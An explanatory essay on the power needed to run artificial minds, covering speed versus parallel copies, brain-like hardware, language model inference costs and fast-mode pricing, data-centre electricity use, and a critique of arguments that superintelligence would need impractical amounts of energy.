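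Cannell argued mainly against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within days or hours. Nobody could manufacture new chips that quickly, so the gains would have to come from software or from taking over more of the existing hardware. The energy needed to switch a bit has little bearing on either. Efficiency matters more over years or decades, but that is also enough time to build more power stations and try other kinds of hardware.

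## The power needed to run an artificial mind faster

The power an artificial mind draws depends on how fast it thinks as well as on how efficient its hardware is. For a group of minds,

power = number of minds × speed-up × energy per subjective second

A subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in one second, however long the machine takes to do it. The speed-up is how many times faster than a person the artificial mind thinks. The energy per subjective second may rise with the speed-up.

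### A thousand copies or a thousandfold speed-up

Suppose a mind draws 1 kilowatt at human speed, and its owner wants a thousand subjective years of work in one calendar year. The owner could run a thousand copies at human speed, one mind at a thousand times human speed, or something in between. The table gives the power each choice needs under three assumptions about energy per operation. The last column gives each choice's speedup over one mind at human speed on a project in which a tenth of the work is serial.

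| Minds | Speed-up of each | Power if energy per operation is constant | If it rises in proportion to speed | If it rises as the square of speed | Project finishes sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 MW | 1 MW | 1 MW | 10 times |
| 100 | 10 | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 92 times |
| 10 | 100 | 1 MW | 100 MW | 10 GW | 530 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 GW | 1 TW | 1,000 times |

A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. The proportional rule comes from the finite-time formula, and the square rule comes from chips whose voltage rises in proportion to their clock speed. No real chip could follow the square rule over a thousandfold range of speeds, because its transistors would fail at one end of the range. A sensible designer would keep the clock speed fixed and spread each step of the mind's thinking over more hardware,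 which keeps the energy per operation roughly constant as long as the steps can be divided.

Copies never need more power than a single fast mind with the same total output, and they usually need less. But they can't replace speed when each step depends on the result of the previous one. In the example, a thousand copies finish the parallel part of the project almost at once. One copy then works through the serial tenth at human speed while the other 999 are idle.

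A mixture of speed and parallelism is often better than either extreme. If energy per operation rises in proportion to speed, ten minds at a hundredfold speed-up together use a tenth as much power as the single fast mind and take only about twice as long.

### Cannell's brain-like machine

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates the power needed to run a machine built like a brain, whose artificial synapses each store a connection strength and compute with it in the same place. He treats 1 kHz, the fastest rate at which neurons fire, as the brain's clock speed.

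| Clock speed | Speed-up | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 | 10 W |
| 1 MHz | 1,000 | 10 kW |
| 1 GHz | 1,000,000 | 10 MW |

Each subjective second takes 10 joules at every speed, so Cannell is assuming constant energy per operation. On his figures, the Churchlands' electronic duplicate, which completes a year of thought in thirty seconds, would draw 10 megawatts. That year of thought would take 88 kilowatt-hours, the same as a 10-watt brain uses in a year, and would cost about $9 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

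Cannell's figure of 10 megawatts for gigahertz speeds is probably too low. His example of a gigahertz chip runs at 1 volt, and charging the same circuit to 1 volt takes about 200 times as much energy as charging it to the brain's 70 millivolts. That would raise the power to 2 gigawatts. His figure of 10 kilowatts for a thousandfold speed-up is at least consistent with his other assumptions, because he calculates that transistors could reach megahertz speeds even at 70 millivolts.

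Cannell thinks ordinary computers would be limited first by moving data from memory. They have to fetch a simulated brain's connection strengths at every step, so the data they move each second is the size of the memory multiplied by the number of steps per second. At a given power, a larger memory therefore has to run more slowly. GPUs have both large, slow memory and small, fast memory, but the memory fast enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy holds only a tiny fraction of what a brain stores.

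His example is a network with 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths, held in memory chips 3 centimetres from the processor. Reading them all once takes about 3 kilojoules, so 100 steps a second would take 300 kilowatts. The calculation uses his disputed model of wires, but its result of 3 picojoules per bit is close to Ho and colleagues' figure of 5 for fetching data from real memory. A brain sends only its neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connection strengths.

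On such a computer, making one mind a thousand times faster would take 300 megawatts for memory reads alone. A thousand copies running in step could share each connection strength as it was read from memory, so their reads would take 300 kilowatts in total. Running the copies would therefore take far less power than speeding up one mind, even if each arithmetic operation used the same energy in both cases. The saving disappears if the copies learn separately, because each then needs its own set of connection strengths.

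### Getting the heat out

A faster mind in the same space also has to get rid of more heat. Cannell spreads the brain's 10 watts over a surface of 0.01 square metres, which gives 1 kilowatt per square metre, about the same as bright sunlight. A thousandfold speed-up brings this to a megawatt per square metre, similar to a GPU. At a millionfold it is a gigawatt per square metre. An object that could lose heat only by radiation would have to be at about 11,500 kelvin to give off that much, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. (A sphere with the brain's volume has nearly five times the area he uses, but it would still be hotter than the Sun.)

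A real machine would pump liquid through itself instead. If the liquid is water and warms by 50°C, removing 10 kilowatts of heat takes about 3 litres a minute, three or four times the flow of blood through a brain. Removing 10 megawatts takes 48 litres a second. No pipework could carry that much water through a machine of about one litre, so the machine has to be bigger.

Signals take longer to cross a bigger machine, which limits how large a fast one can be. If a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel the length of the brain's longest fibres, the equivalent signal in a machine running a million times faster has 5 nanoseconds, enough for an electrical signal to cover about 75 centimetres. At the heat density of a GPU, a machine using 10 megawatts needs 10 square metres of chips, which might just fit into that space as a stack of water-cooled sheets. One using two gigawatts needs 2,000 square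 metres, which would not fit. Heat density is therefore a severe problem at this speed. It is manageable at a thousandfold speed-up, because the signal has 5 microseconds and can travel 750 metres, so the machine could fill a data centre.

### Hanson's emulated minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. He reasons that the brain is highly parallel, so an em can run faster by spreading the same work over more hardware. Above what he calls the "top cheap" speed, cost rises faster than speed.

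*Scales*, an extract from the book, estimates the top cheap speed from the delays in sending signals and in computing when neurons fire. Electrical signals travel one million to 300 million times faster than signals in neurons, so signal delays would allow at least a millionfold speed-up in a machine the size of a brain. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a parallel program needs 10,000 switching cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, the em runs about a million times faster than a person.

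That calculation uses the switching time of the fastest known circuits, but processors are much slower. At an ordinary clock speed of 1 GHz, 10,000 cycles take 10 microseconds, which gives a speed-up of only 2,000 times. Hanson also says that a millionfold speed-up is feasible only if energy and cooling are cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

He expects ems to run on reversible hardware, and to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. The equal split follows from the finite-time formula. An operation that lasts a time τ ties up hardware for that long, at a cost of *h*τ, where *h* is the rent per second. It also loses energy that costs *c*/τ, where *c* depends on the device and the price of energy. The total,

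cost per operation = *h*τ + *c*/τ

is lowest when the two terms are equal. Running each device ten times faster than this ideal makes every operation about five times as expensive. An em in a hurry should therefore rent more devices before it speeds up the ones it has.

Hanson thinks most working ems would run at about a thousand times human speed. They would live in dense cities where cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume, carrying slushy ice in and nearly boiling water out. Ems at that speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay. Managers and programmers would run faster than other workers, since their work is harder to divide.

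### Why language models write one token at a time

Language models already show the same trade-offs on a small scale. A model writes each token by working out which tokens could plausibly follow all the preceding text, so it can't begin the tenth token until it has chosen the ninth. But it can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, because the whole text is already there.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates how fast this can go. A chip can read the model's parameters (its stored numbers) while it does the two operations that each one needs, so the time per token is whichever takes longer:

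time per token = max(bytes in the model / memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × users / FLOP/s)

On an H100 using 16-bit numbers, reading the model's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic until about 300 users share the chip. Up to that point, each reading serves all the users, so adding another uses very little extra energy and, in this simple formula, doesn't slow anyone down.

In practice, sharing a chip slows everyone down sooner. Each conversation has its own stored data about the text so far, which the chip must read for that user alone. When a model runs on several chips, each extra user also adds to the data the chips must exchange. So a company that wants faster replies serves fewer users at once, which raises the energy used per token.

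Adding chips also makes a model faster, because each chip then has fewer parameters to read. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in each layer, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, needs about 320 exchanges per token. The figures in the table come from a simplified version of Erdil's formula, applied to this model on H100s. The energy column gives the total energy used to produce one token for each user being served, assuming each chip draws its share of a server's 10.2 kilowatts.

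| GPUs | Exchanging results | Reading memory | Tokens per second for each user | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 0 | 42 ms | 24 | 54 J |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 | 66 J |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 | 141 J |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 | 790 J |

Going from one GPU to eight makes the model more than six times as fast and uses 22 percent more energy. Going from eight to 26 makes it one and a half times as fast but doubles the energy used. Adding GPUs beyond 26 uses more energy and slows the model down. This system's "top cheap speed," in Hanson's terms, is around 150 tokens a second.

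The number of users matters even more than the number of chips. With eight GPUs, each token takes 66 joules for a single user but would take only 0.22 joules if 300 users shared the chips. The figures for few users are probably too high, since a chip draws less than its full power while waiting for data.

Bigger models are also slower. By Erdil's rule of thumb, the top speed falls as the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger generates text at a tenth of the speed. Google's PaLM models fit this fairly well. At their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

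### Measured speeds

Erdil's curves come from a model, though he checked them against the speeds and prices of real providers. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a public benchmark, now called InferenceX, that provides direct measurements. It runs the same language models on different chips and records each chip's total output and the speed each user gets.

Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives some results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. A user whose request ran alone got 220 tokens a second. When each user got 50, each GPU handled 6,083 tokens a second, at a computing cost of 10 cents per million. Running one request alone therefore makes it 4.4 times faster, but each GPU handles at most 1/27 as many tokens. The 6,083 may include tokens the model read as well as those it wrote, in which case the fall in written text is smaller.

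InferenceX also compares energy per token, but SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* describes the measure as "provisioned" energy. That counts the power a data centre has to set aside for each chip, whether or not the chip uses it. This figure automatically rises when a chip produces fewer tokens per second, so it can't show how much more electricity a fast reply actually uses.

Newer GPUs improve total output more than speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth grows two- or threefold with each generation, but the delay before the first data arrives hasn't improved at all. Software can hide some of the delay. A program called TileRT, which runs all of a model's steps as one continuous job, reached up to 500 tokens a second per user on a single server of B200s.

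### Guessing ahead and on-chip memory

*Speculative decoding* partly avoids the need to generate one token at a time. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues from there. The acceptance rule is designed so that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

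The large model reads its parameters once per pass, so several tokens share the time and energy of one reading. Erdil found that if the large model accepts 80 percent of guesses, the technique raises the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66 percent at the same cost per token, and doubles that of the 405-billion-parameter version. At that acceptance rate, each pass produces at most about five tokens on average, however far ahead the small model guesses. The method works because much of any text is predictable. It helps least where the large model's output differs from the small model's guesses.

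A more expensive remedy is to keep the whole model in memory on the processing chips. Such memory is much faster than main memory and, by Horowitz's figures, takes far less energy to read. But each chip holds very little of it, so a large model needs many chips or very large ones. Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate, ran the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU-based provider and 23 times as fast as the median.

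On-chip memory can therefore both raise speed and reduce the energy spent moving data. The energy saving is largest for a single user, because no other users share the memory fetches.

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* puts human reading speed at about 10 tokens a second. Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips writes nearly a hundred times faster. This suggests that large speed-ups over people don't require exotic hardware, although writing speed isn't the same as thinking speed, since a model may need more tokens than a person needs thoughts.

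### What fast modes cost

Several AI companies now sell the same model at more than one speed. The table compares the price per token with the standard price.

| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fast mode, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Anthropic fast mode, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, late 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
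| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | up to 8 times | 6 times |

Willison's *7th February 2026* (2026) records the launch price of Anthropic's service, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* gives the current price. OpenAI's speed figure comes from Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026), and its price comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 50 percent discount from the standard rate for batch work.

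*The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that fast modes run on ordinary GPUs that serve fewer people at once. The chips cost the same per hour either way, so each token costs more. Fast modes can also use special hardware. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that ran on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times faster than standard. The Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra runs on NVIDIA GPUs.

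Prices depend on competition, spare capacity and what customers will pay, as well as on chip time. If they covered only chip time, a doubled price would mean that each chip produced half as many tokens, and the energy per token would at most double. But Anthropic's price for faster output fell from six times the standard price to twice in less than a year, for the same advertised speed-up. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on its newer GPT-6.2 Astra and will charge six times from 1 March 2027, though the energy used per token won't double on that date.

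### Many attempts or one long chain

Since serving many requests together is so efficient, it is tempting to replace one long chain of reasoning with many short attempts. This works well when each attempt has a fair chance of success and someone can recognise a correct answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

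Suppose a problem takes 100 steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time. A single attempt succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, but a thousand attempts have a 99.7 percent chance of including a correct one. If the problem takes 300 steps, a single attempt succeeds about once in five million tries, so a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail.

Checking the work along the way is far more efficient. If four copies try each step and a reliable checker passes a correct result to the next step, they solve the 300-step problem 99.8 percent of the time, using about four times the energy of one attempt instead of a thousand times. The extra copies don't shorten the work, which still takes 300 steps in sequence.

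Tests can check software and proof-checking programs can check formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a new scientific theory. A vote among the attempts can replace a checker only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. The attempts also have to fail independently, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

When a problem needs one long chain, solving it takes much longer than generating the same number of tokens in parallel. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, run side by side at 50 tokens a second each, finish in a little over three minutes. One chain of ten million tokens takes 2.3 days at that speed, or 3.7 hours at 750 tokens a second. The chain probably also uses more energy, even at the slower speed, because the parallel attempts can share every reading of the model's parameters, while the chain can share them only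 with other users' requests, and its notes on the text so far get longer with every token.

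## The brain's one-percent share of world power, and the power available to AI

The power that all human brains use is a useful yardstick for the power available to artificial minds.

### Where the one percent comes from

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and at 20 watts each their brains draw 164 gigawatts. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the world's primary energy consumption as 177,000 terawatt-hours in 2024. Primary energy is the energy in coal, oil, gas and other sources before anyone turns it into electricity or motion. A terawatt-hour is the energy that a terawatt delivers in one hour, and a year has about 8,766 hours, so the average power was 20.2 terawatts. The share is then

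164 gigawatts / 20,200 gigawatts = 0.8 percent

The brains' 164 gigawatts are not included in the 20 terawatts, because energy statistics leave out the food people eat. The one percent is therefore a ratio of the two figures rather than a share of the total. The table shows how the ratio changes with what is counted.

| What is counted | Per person | All 8.2 billion people | Compared with | Ratio |
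|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, usual figure | 20 W | 164 GW | all primary energy | 0.8% |
| Brain, low figure | 12 W | 98 GW | all primary energy | 0.5% |
| Brain, usual figure | 20 W | 164 GW | electricity generated | 4.5% |
| Whole body | 100 W | 820 GW | all primary energy | 4% |
| Producing the food | about 370 W | 3 TW | all primary energy | 15% |
| Everything people use energy for | 2,460 W | 20 TW | all primary energy | 100% |

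The 0.8 percent figure is the right one for showing how small a share of humanity's energy use goes to thinking, because it compares food with fuel, and both are chemical energy. Using 12 watts per brain hardly changes that conclusion.

Machines run on electricity, though, and the world generated only about 31,800 terawatt-hours of it in 2025, an average of 3.6 terawatts. The brains' power is equivalent to 4.5 percent of that supply, or about 5 percent of the electricity that reaches customers. Electricity is the better base for estimating how many machines today's power stations could run. A gas-fired power station loses around half of its fuel's energy as heat, so a kilowatt of electricity may take two kilowatts of gas.

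The whole-body figure suits comparisons with a complete data centre, since a brain needs a heart and lungs much as a chip needs pumps and fans. An estimate of the fuel needed for a person's thinking should include food production. The American food system uses about 500 gigawatts, roughly 15 percent of the country's energy, while American brains use 6.6 gigawatts. The table applies the same 15 percent to the whole world, which is only a rough guess.

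None of these figures includes the sunlight that falls on crops. If a crop stores half a percent of that sunlight as food, feeding one brain takes 4 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20 percent would produce 800 watts of electricity from the same light, 40 times the brain's power draw.

People use an average of about 2.5 kilowatts each, counting homes, transport, factories and everything else. A 1-kilowatt machine therefore adds less to world demand than one more person does. But this average is a poor measure of how much energy AI could save, because people whose jobs a machine takes over still heat their homes.

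### How much power data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Our World in Data cites. That was 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Centres built mainly for AI used 155 of those terawatt-hours, about a third. Estimates vary considerably, and S&P Global's figure for all data centres is about 60 percent higher, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining.

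The newest projection comes from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. According to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, it projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they aren't yet in force. The figure is slightly higher than the 950 terawatt-hours projected in the IEA's special report on AI earlier in the year.

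The range for 2035 is much wider. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 report, projects about 700 terawatt-hours if adoption is weaker than expected, 970 if efficiency improves quickly, and more than 1,700 if AI use grows rapidly. Khattak's *AI's energy hunger redraws map of global power demand* gives the agency's central case as up to 1,200.

| | Terawatt-hours per year | Average power | Compared with all human brains |
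|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 | 18 GW | 11% |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 55 GW | 34% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2030 | 465 | 53 GW | 32% |
| All data centres, 2030 | 1,000 | 114 GW | 70% |
| All data centres, 2035, slow adoption | 700 | 80 GW | 49% |
| All data centres, 2035, high efficiency | 970 | 111 GW | 68% |
| All data centres, 2035, central case | 1,200 | 137 GW | 84% |
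| All data centres, 2035, take-off | 1,700 | 194 GW | 118% |

AI-focused data centres therefore already draw as much power as 900 million brains. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their consumption rose 50 percent in 2025 and projects that it will triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25 percent a year. At 50 percent a year, AI would use as much power as all human brains by about 2031, and at 25 percent by about 2035.

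The scenarios differ little before 2030 because, as Ritchie explains in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, data centres take several years to build, and shortages of chips and local power limit how much anyone can speed this up. She puts the high and low cases for 2030 within about 100 terawatt-hours of the central one.

It's harder to find out what this electricity is used for. Ritchie assumes that people send chatbots 10 billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That comes to 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 percent of what AI-focused data centres use. The rest presumably goes to training, video, agents, search summaries, advertising and other uses, but companies don't publish a breakdown.

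### How many minds a gigawatt could run

If machines matched the brain's efficiency, a gigawatt would run 50 million minds. The table also gives the number of minds if each draws 1 kilowatt or 100 kilowatts. Those power draws are close to what NVIDIA's Rubin chips would need for brain-like work, which is 660 watts if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 66 kilowatts if it performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

| Power supply | Minds at 20 W | Minds at 1 kW | Minds at 100 kW |
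|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, one large reactor | 50 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 900 million | 18 million | 180,000 |
| All data centres, 2030 | 5.7 billion | 114 million | 1.1 million |
| All electricity generated, 2025 | 180 billion | 3.6 billion | 36 million |

A machine can also work around the clock. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year, so a million machine minds would work more hours than four million employees.

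Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, started from hardware instead of power, dividing the computing capacity of all the world's machines by published estimates of the brain's. She took the world total to be at least 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. With her median estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a brain, turning every computer on Earth over to AI would have added only a hundred to a thousand minds, and even with the lowest estimate, fewer than a hundred million.

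Ten years later, AI-focused data centres alone can do much more. If all of their 18 gigawatts ran hardware as efficiently as an H100 in practice, at 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, they would perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is enough for 5,000 minds by Grace's median estimate of the brain's computation, or 5 million by Carlsmith's middle estimate. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than any plausible error in the electricity figures.

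The count could also rise without new power stations. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, though people have used the savings to run more demanding tasks.

### Why an inefficient machine can be cheap

Byrnes points out that electricity is cheap compared with wages, and the gap is large. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 1-kilowatt mind uses 10 cents of electricity an hour, while the US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. A machine could draw 72 kilowatts, 3,600 times the brain's power, before its electricity cost that much. It could draw 500 kilowatts before its electricity cost as much as a worker who earns $50 an hour.

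Wages are so much higher because they have to cover all of a person's living costs. The brain's energy is also expensive, because it comes from food. If 2,000 kilocalories cost $10, food energy costs about $4.30 a kilowatt-hour, 43 times the price of electricity. Feeding a 20-watt brain therefore costs about 9 cents an hour, nearly as much as the electricity for a machine that uses fifty times as much energy.

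Electricity is only a small part of what a machine costs, so an inefficient machine is expensive mainly because it needs more chips. A leading AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including the computers. If all of it has to be replaced after five years, that adds about $1 an hour for each kilowatt, ten times the electricity bill. A 1-kilowatt mind would then cost about $1.10 an hour, well below any American wage, but a 100-kilowatt mind would cost over $100. At that rate, a machine could draw only about 6 kilowatts before it cost more than a minimum-wage worker.

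The 10-cent price assumes that there is enough electricity for everyone. In a shortage, AI companies could outbid almost everyone else. If a 1-kilowatt machine did work worth $20 an hour, its owner would still make a profit with electricity at $10 a kilowatt-hour, a hundred times the assumed price. Households and aluminium smelters would have to cut back long before the price rose that high. The IEA does not expect data centres to raise prices everywhere, because a grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more customers.

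### What limits the supply in 2026

The world as a whole isn't short of electricity for AI. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that consumption will grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year until 2030. That adds 125 gigawatts of average power each year, three-quarters of what all human brains use. Ritchie reports that data centres account for only about 9 percent of the expected growth, though the share could reach half in the United States.

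The difficulty is getting power to particular places quickly. Data centres use 5 percent of the electricity in the United States, more than 20 percent in Ireland and over a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. A company can build one in two or three years, but in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. By January 2026, large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 gigawatts to a grid whose record demand was 85 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, which makes it hard for the grid operator to plan.

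Some American developers want to avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this by 2030. But an AI data centre needs power all the time, and its demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so developers have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than they expect to use. Gas turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and a new turbine can take around five years to arrive. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building.

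Chip supply is a separate limit, which building more power stations would not remove. The agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to last until at least the end of 2027. Production is enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Even if all of those servers ran 1-kilowatt minds, the world could add only about 25 million minds a year.

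Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios in the IEA's new outlook changed little from the year before, despite the war in the Middle East and a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that the IEA calls the "largest energy shock in history".

### How far the supply could grow

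Technology companies are already paying for new sources of power. Slides from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describe them as the largest corporate buyers of renewable electricity under long-term contracts. They have also led in signing deals with existing nuclear plants and with developers of small reactors and batteries.

In the longer run, sunlight could supply far more power. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of it, more than 8,000 times what civilisation uses. A solar farm produces perhaps 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so farms on 1 percent of the world's land would produce about 15 terawatts. That is four times the world's current electricity generation and enough for 15 billion minds at 1 kilowatt each, though running them at night would take a huge amount of storage. Nothing on this scale could be built soon, because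 it would need vastly more transformers and power lines, which are already in short supply.

Heat would eventually limit how much power could be used on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and 20 terawatts spread over the planet's surface is only 0.04 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps a little over 2 watts per square metre. Getting to 1 watt per square metre by burning fuel or splitting atoms would take about 510 terawatts, or 25 times today's energy use. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

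Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where a satellite on the right path is in sunlight almost all the time. In November 2025 Google said that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and that a solar panel in orbit could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

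Sceptics often point to cooling as a problem, but anyone who could build a gigawatt of solar panels in space could probably manage the radiators too. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a gigawatt needs at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiator. The solar panels for the same gigawatt would cover about 2.5 square kilometres.

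Cost is a more serious objection. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre, so free sunlight can't save much, and a failed chip is hard to replace in orbit. A kilowatt of power on the ground costs about $4,400 over five years. If a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for every kilowatt it supplies, launching it at $1,500 a kilogram costs $15,000 per kilowatt. At the $200 a kilogram that Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s, the launch would cost $2,000 per kilowatt, which leaves $2,400 for the panels, radiators and any repairs. The better argument for orbit is that it avoids the ten-year wait for a grid connection. That advantage shrinks if grids catch up before launch prices fall. A satellite also needs the same scarce memory chips as a data centre on the ground.

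## The argument that superintelligence would need too much energy

Several scientists have argued that the energy supply rules out superintelligence, or at least postpones it for a long time. Their estimates of the power it would need range from 10 terawatts, about half of what civilisation uses, to 2 percent of the Sun's output.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss made this argument in *What, Me Worry?* (2015), an essay on why he doesn't share most fears about AI. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, while the brain draws about 10 watts. The gap is a factor of 10¹², or 40 doublings. He assumed that the efficiency of computers doubles every three years, so closing the gap would take 120 years. He saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, but he thought 40 doublings extremely unlikely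 without a change in how computers compute.

Krauss didn't explain where the 10 terawatts came from, so Sandberg tried to reconstruct the figure in his 2016 reply. He estimated that the average computer then in use, including old machines, consumed 25 nanojoules (2.5 × 10⁻⁸ joules) per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for a brain.

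The choice of computer matters as much as the estimate for the brain. Sandberg gives a figure of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation for NVIDIA's Titan X, a good GPU at the time. At that efficiency, the same 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would have taken 16 gigawatts. On NVIDIA's Rubin, at the efficiency assumed earlier for real use, they would take about 260 megawatts, though with less precise arithmetic.

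Sandberg also made a quick plausibility check. GPUs in 2015 could already transcribe speech fairly well on about 100 watts. If a whole mind needed 10 terawatts, such a GPU would be doing a hundred-billionth of what a brain does, but understanding speech is surely a larger share of the brain's work than that.

Krauss's doubling time of three years was closer to the truth than Sandberg's correction to 1.57 years, which would cut the wait from 120 years to 63. Sandberg's rate held in the twentieth century, but since 2000 the doubling time has been about 2.7 years. However, Krauss's 120 years is the wait for a machine that thinks on 10 watts. By his own figures, a machine that thinks on 100 megawatts, the power of a large data centre, would take only 17 doublings, or about 50 years.

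Sandberg's general complaint was that anyone who assumes a number of operations for the brain and converts it to energy can get "any answer you want". He added that a person who wants reassurance that something can't happen needs a tighter constraint.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, made the argument at greater length in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). They propose an equation:

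power = brain's power × relative inefficiency × group size × superiority

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's power | 12 W | an estimate for one human brain |
| Relative inefficiency | 2.7 × 10¹³ | the energy needed to simulate mouse brain tissue |
| Group size | 8 billion, or 1 in the optimistic case | the world's population, or one person |
| Superiority | 3 | a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's |

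The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2 percent of the Sun's output. In the optimistic case, where the machine has to outdo only one person, it is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is still 48 times what civilisation uses and about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on present kinds of hardware. Like Krauss, they don't think it is impossible in principle. They compare their formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy from a series of guesses, and invite readers to try different values.

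### Inefficiency at simulating cells

The inefficiency figure comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took more than eight hours. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at the same slow speed would take 2.7 gigawatts if power scales in proportion.

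Stiefel and Coggan compare 2.7 gigawatts with the brain's 12 watts and state a ratio of 9 × 10⁸, but the correct ratio is 2.25 × 10⁸. They then multiply by 30,000 to allow for the slowness, which is reasonable because the fair comparison is energy per second of thought. They put that energy at 7.7 × 10¹³ joules, and a brain uses 12 joules in a second, so the final ratio should be about 6.5 × 10¹² instead of 2.7 × 10¹³.

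This error makes every later result about four times too large. Correcting it lowers the optimistic estimate from 970 terawatts to 230, which is still too much for the machine to be practical.

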